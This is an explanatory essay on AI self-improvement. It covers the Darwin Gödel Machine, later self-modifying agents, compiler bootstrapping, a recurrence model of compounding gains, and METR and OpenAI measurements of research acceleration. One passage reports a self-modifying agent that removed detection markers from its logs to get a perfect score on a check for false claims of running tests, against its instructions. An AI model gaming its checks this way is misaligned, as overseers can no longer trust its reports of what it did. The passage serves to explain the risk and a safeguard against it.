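An older idea for such a system demanded proof of every improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes, a feasible version had to wait for capable language models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. Their system began with one coding agent that had two tools, a shell and a file editor, and then went through 80 rounds:

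1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores and few offspring raise an agent's chances, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

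Keeping weaker agents preserves variety, as AlphaEvolve's database does. The share of faults the agents repaired on SWE-bench Verified, a set drawn from real software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The share of tasks they solved on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to manage long contexts and a form of peer review.

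A version in which the original agent made all the modifications did worse than the full system. This is the most useful comparison for judging whether gains compound, because it suggests that improved agents were also better at making improvements. A version without the archive, in which each agent built on the one before, also did worse.

The 50.0% is probably somewhat inflated, since it is the score of the best of many agents, and the same benchmark guided the search. But the changes also helped on other benchmarks and when the researchers put different models into the finished agent, so they weren't merely tuned to one test or model.

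A run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, or $275 for each new agent. If each repaired fault is worth $50, an agent that repairs 30 more faults per hundred attempts than the original recovers the $22,000 after about 1,470 attempts, provided it uses no more tokens per attempt.

The system also gamed one of its measures. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked it to fix a fault in which agents falsely claimed to have run tests. The scoring function detected such claims using markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers could trace the change because the archive keeps each agent's code and ancestry. Zelikman and colleagues had the same problem with the deleted limits. As with the false speed-ups in kernel tests, the remedy is to keep the scoring code out of the system's reach.

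### Later systems and the role of the weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at coding will be better at improving its own code. This is plausible because changing the agent is a coding task. However, Zelikman and colleagues had already warned that an improver can do better on ordinary tasks without being better at improving itself.

According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine takes account of this by using the performance of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, to guide its search. Suppose agent A repairs 40% of faults and its descendants average 38%, while agent B repairs 35% and its descendants average 44%. Selection by an agent's own score favours A, but selection by clade favours B because its code has proved a better starting point.

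The Darwin Gödel Machine also could not change its own rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also change their own modification procedure. Gödel Agent does this by replacing parts of its program while it runs. A flaw in the procedure can then spread to all later changes, so outside tests matter even more.

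None of these systems changes the weights of the model that does the rewriting. Zhang and colleagues write that an agent could in principle rewrite its training scripts and train a new model, but they left this to future work because it takes so much computation. The agents on PostTrainBench do change the weights of other, smaller models.

Newer models have brought larger gains than rewriting the harness, which can only draw out abilities the model already has. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Darwin Gödel Machine went from 20.0% to 50.0%. About a year later, Xia and colleagues found that an agent with only a shell reached 70.6% on the same benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that writing tools during the task added less than five points. The comparison is rough, because the starting agents differed and Zhang and colleagues estimated the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores from part of the benchmark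 to save money.

### One-time and compounding gains

Compilers show how a program can improve itself once and then stop. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so they can compile their own source code. Suppose programmers add optimisations that make compiled programs take 30% less time, and the old compiler needs 100 seconds to compile the new source. The resulting compiler can apply the optimisations to other programs, but it also needs about 100 seconds to compile that source because the old compiler produced its machine code without them. When it compiles its own source, it produces a version that does the same work in 70 seconds. Repeating the process with that version produces an identical program. GCC, a widely used compiler, has a build process that compares the last two versions and treats any difference as a sign of a bug.

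The compiler stops improving because a faster version still applies the same list of optimisation rules. The letter workflow has the same limitation, since answering letters more efficiently doesn't make the model better at finding further savings. An improver that generates and tests ideas is different, because a better version may find changes that the old one would have missed.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky examined the general question of how much further improvement becomes possible when a system uses its intelligence to become more intelligent in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and thought it might well be high. He argued partly from evolution, which produced humans from ape-like ancestors in a fairly short time and with brains only a few times larger. Critics reply that much of the human advantage comes from knowledge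 that societies accumulated, which a single improved mind wouldn't automatically have.

A simple recurrence makes the question more exact. Let gₙ be the gain from round n, in points on some scale of ability, and let every point gained in one round make r points possible in the next:

gₙ₊₁ = r × gₙ

If r is below 1, the gains shrink with each round and their total approaches g₁/(1 − r). If r is 1, every round brings the same gain. If r is above 1, the gains grow without limit. The table starts with a gain of 10 points.

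| r | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | none |
| 1.2 | 74.4 | 259.6 | none |

The compiler has an r of zero. But an r below 1 can still produce a large total gain. With r = 0.9, the total approaches ten times the first gain. The recurrence also leaves out time. Ten rounds of editing a harness may take a week, while ten rounds that each need a three-month training run take two and a half years.

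### Diminishing returns and scarce experiments

One reply to Yudkowsky is that r won't stay constant, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Suppose r is 1.5 after the first round and falls by 0.1 each time. The gains then rise from 10 points to 36 in the sixth round, stay at 36 in the seventh, and shrink after that. The gains grow throughout the first five rounds, so early acceleration is weak evidence about where the process ends.

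Another reply concerns inputs other than thinking. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and faster thinking doesn't supply more chips. A common simple model treats the two inputs as equally important:

pace of research = √(labour × compute for experiments)

Ten times as much labour then raises the pace only 3.2-fold, and a hundred times as much raises it tenfold. This form assumes that extra labour can partly make up for scarce compute, for instance by designing better experiments or writing kernels that get more computation from the same chips.

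The limit is stricter if nothing can make up for the scarce input. This case comes up in the LessWrong discussion of a model of research speed-ups by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. If work other than coding took half of the researchers' time and remains a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast coding can at most double their output. The employee who approves letters limits the energy company in the same way. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the model's assumptions.

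In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI expects both limits to matter. As automation advances, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Compute already limits progress and may become more important as other obstacles shrink.

These replies give reasons for r to fall over time, but they don't prove that it is below 1. Better models and more chips can push it up again, and we can only tell which effect is larger in a given year by measuring.

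### Measurements at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside measurement so far. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

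Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's less precise overall judgement, which is that the true figure could be 1.3 or 3. Lorica reports results from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

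METR also points out that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would have risen by only about 20%. Anthropic told METR that the models mostly assist researchers and seldom make contributions entirely on their own.

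A doubling of the yearly pace doesn't show whether r is above 1. If researchers went from having no useful agents to having good ones, and the agents then stopped improving, the pace might go from 1 to 2 and stay there. If the gains compound, it might go from 1 to 2 and then to 4. Both cases look the same after one year. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, which favours further acceleration, but it has little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

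Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that even the present pace requires a very large increase in researchers' speed.

1. Models improve through both training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows as before and overall progress doubles, algorithms must advance more than twice as fast. For example, if they supplied half of earlier progress, they must now advance three times as fast, and if they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
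2. By the square-root model, the labour behind the algorithms must have grown by the square of that number, so four- to ninefold.
3. The faster pace also uses up easy ideas faster, so keeping it up takes a growing amount of labour. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold.

Cotra's model therefore includes both diminishing returns and scarce experiments. She still finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated their own speed-up at up to twelve times, close to Cotra's figure. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

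### Measurements at OpenAI

A survey points to a smaller effect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a second report under that title, asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

The square-root model can turn these answers into an estimate. If a team with agents and 70% of its compute is as productive as a team with all its compute and no agents, the agents multiply labour by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The answer about staff gives 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Both are far below ten. The survey collected 101 people's guesses about a hypothetical trade at a different company, so it can't refute Cotra's estimate, but it shows how much such estimates depend on the evidence used.

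OpenAI's benchmark results also show less acceleration. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI measured a rise of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, but the two periods overlap, which hides part of any recent change.

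From March to October, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. Some of that increase may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Success varied widely by type of task. The table adds a figure for research infrastructure from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

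| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

Writing serving code is the closest of these to a model improving the software that runs it, and it has the lowest success rate. If the other kinds of work come to take almost no time, serving code will take up a growing share of researchers' time. The tasks may differ in difficulty, since researchers probably hand over routine monitoring but ask for help with serving code when it is hard.

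In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts of rapid self-improvement rely too much on benchmarks, which favour clear-cut tasks. The length of real task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts imply. This is a good reason to doubt extrapolations from benchmarks, but the agents still improved, and the share of longer tasks they completed nearly tripled in seven months.

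People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that researchers credited every central idea behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, to a person. For another, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that some of the people who worked on the initial training had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The return on reinvestment depends heavily on agents contributing ideas, because an agent that only implements human ideas faster will eventually have to wait for the next one.

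### The share of self-written tools

Neither company's figures show how much of the progress came from tools that models wrote for their own use. METR's 80% covers every use of AI in research, from answering questions to writing training code. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw records of improvements in inference efficiency and chip use, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish explains, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. OpenAI's percentages are success rates, so they don't show how much each kind of work contributes to better models.

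The closest published figure is for serving software. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that OpenAI credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to cut the total cost of serving its models by 20%. A model can evidently help with such code even if agents rarely finish the work alone. After a 20% cut, the same money pays for 25% more tokens. If agents did all the labour of research and OpenAI spent the whole saving on more agent labour, the square-root model implies that research would go about 12% faster with the same compute for experiments. For this gain to compound, the faster research would have to lead to another saving of similar size in software that is already 20% cheaper to run.
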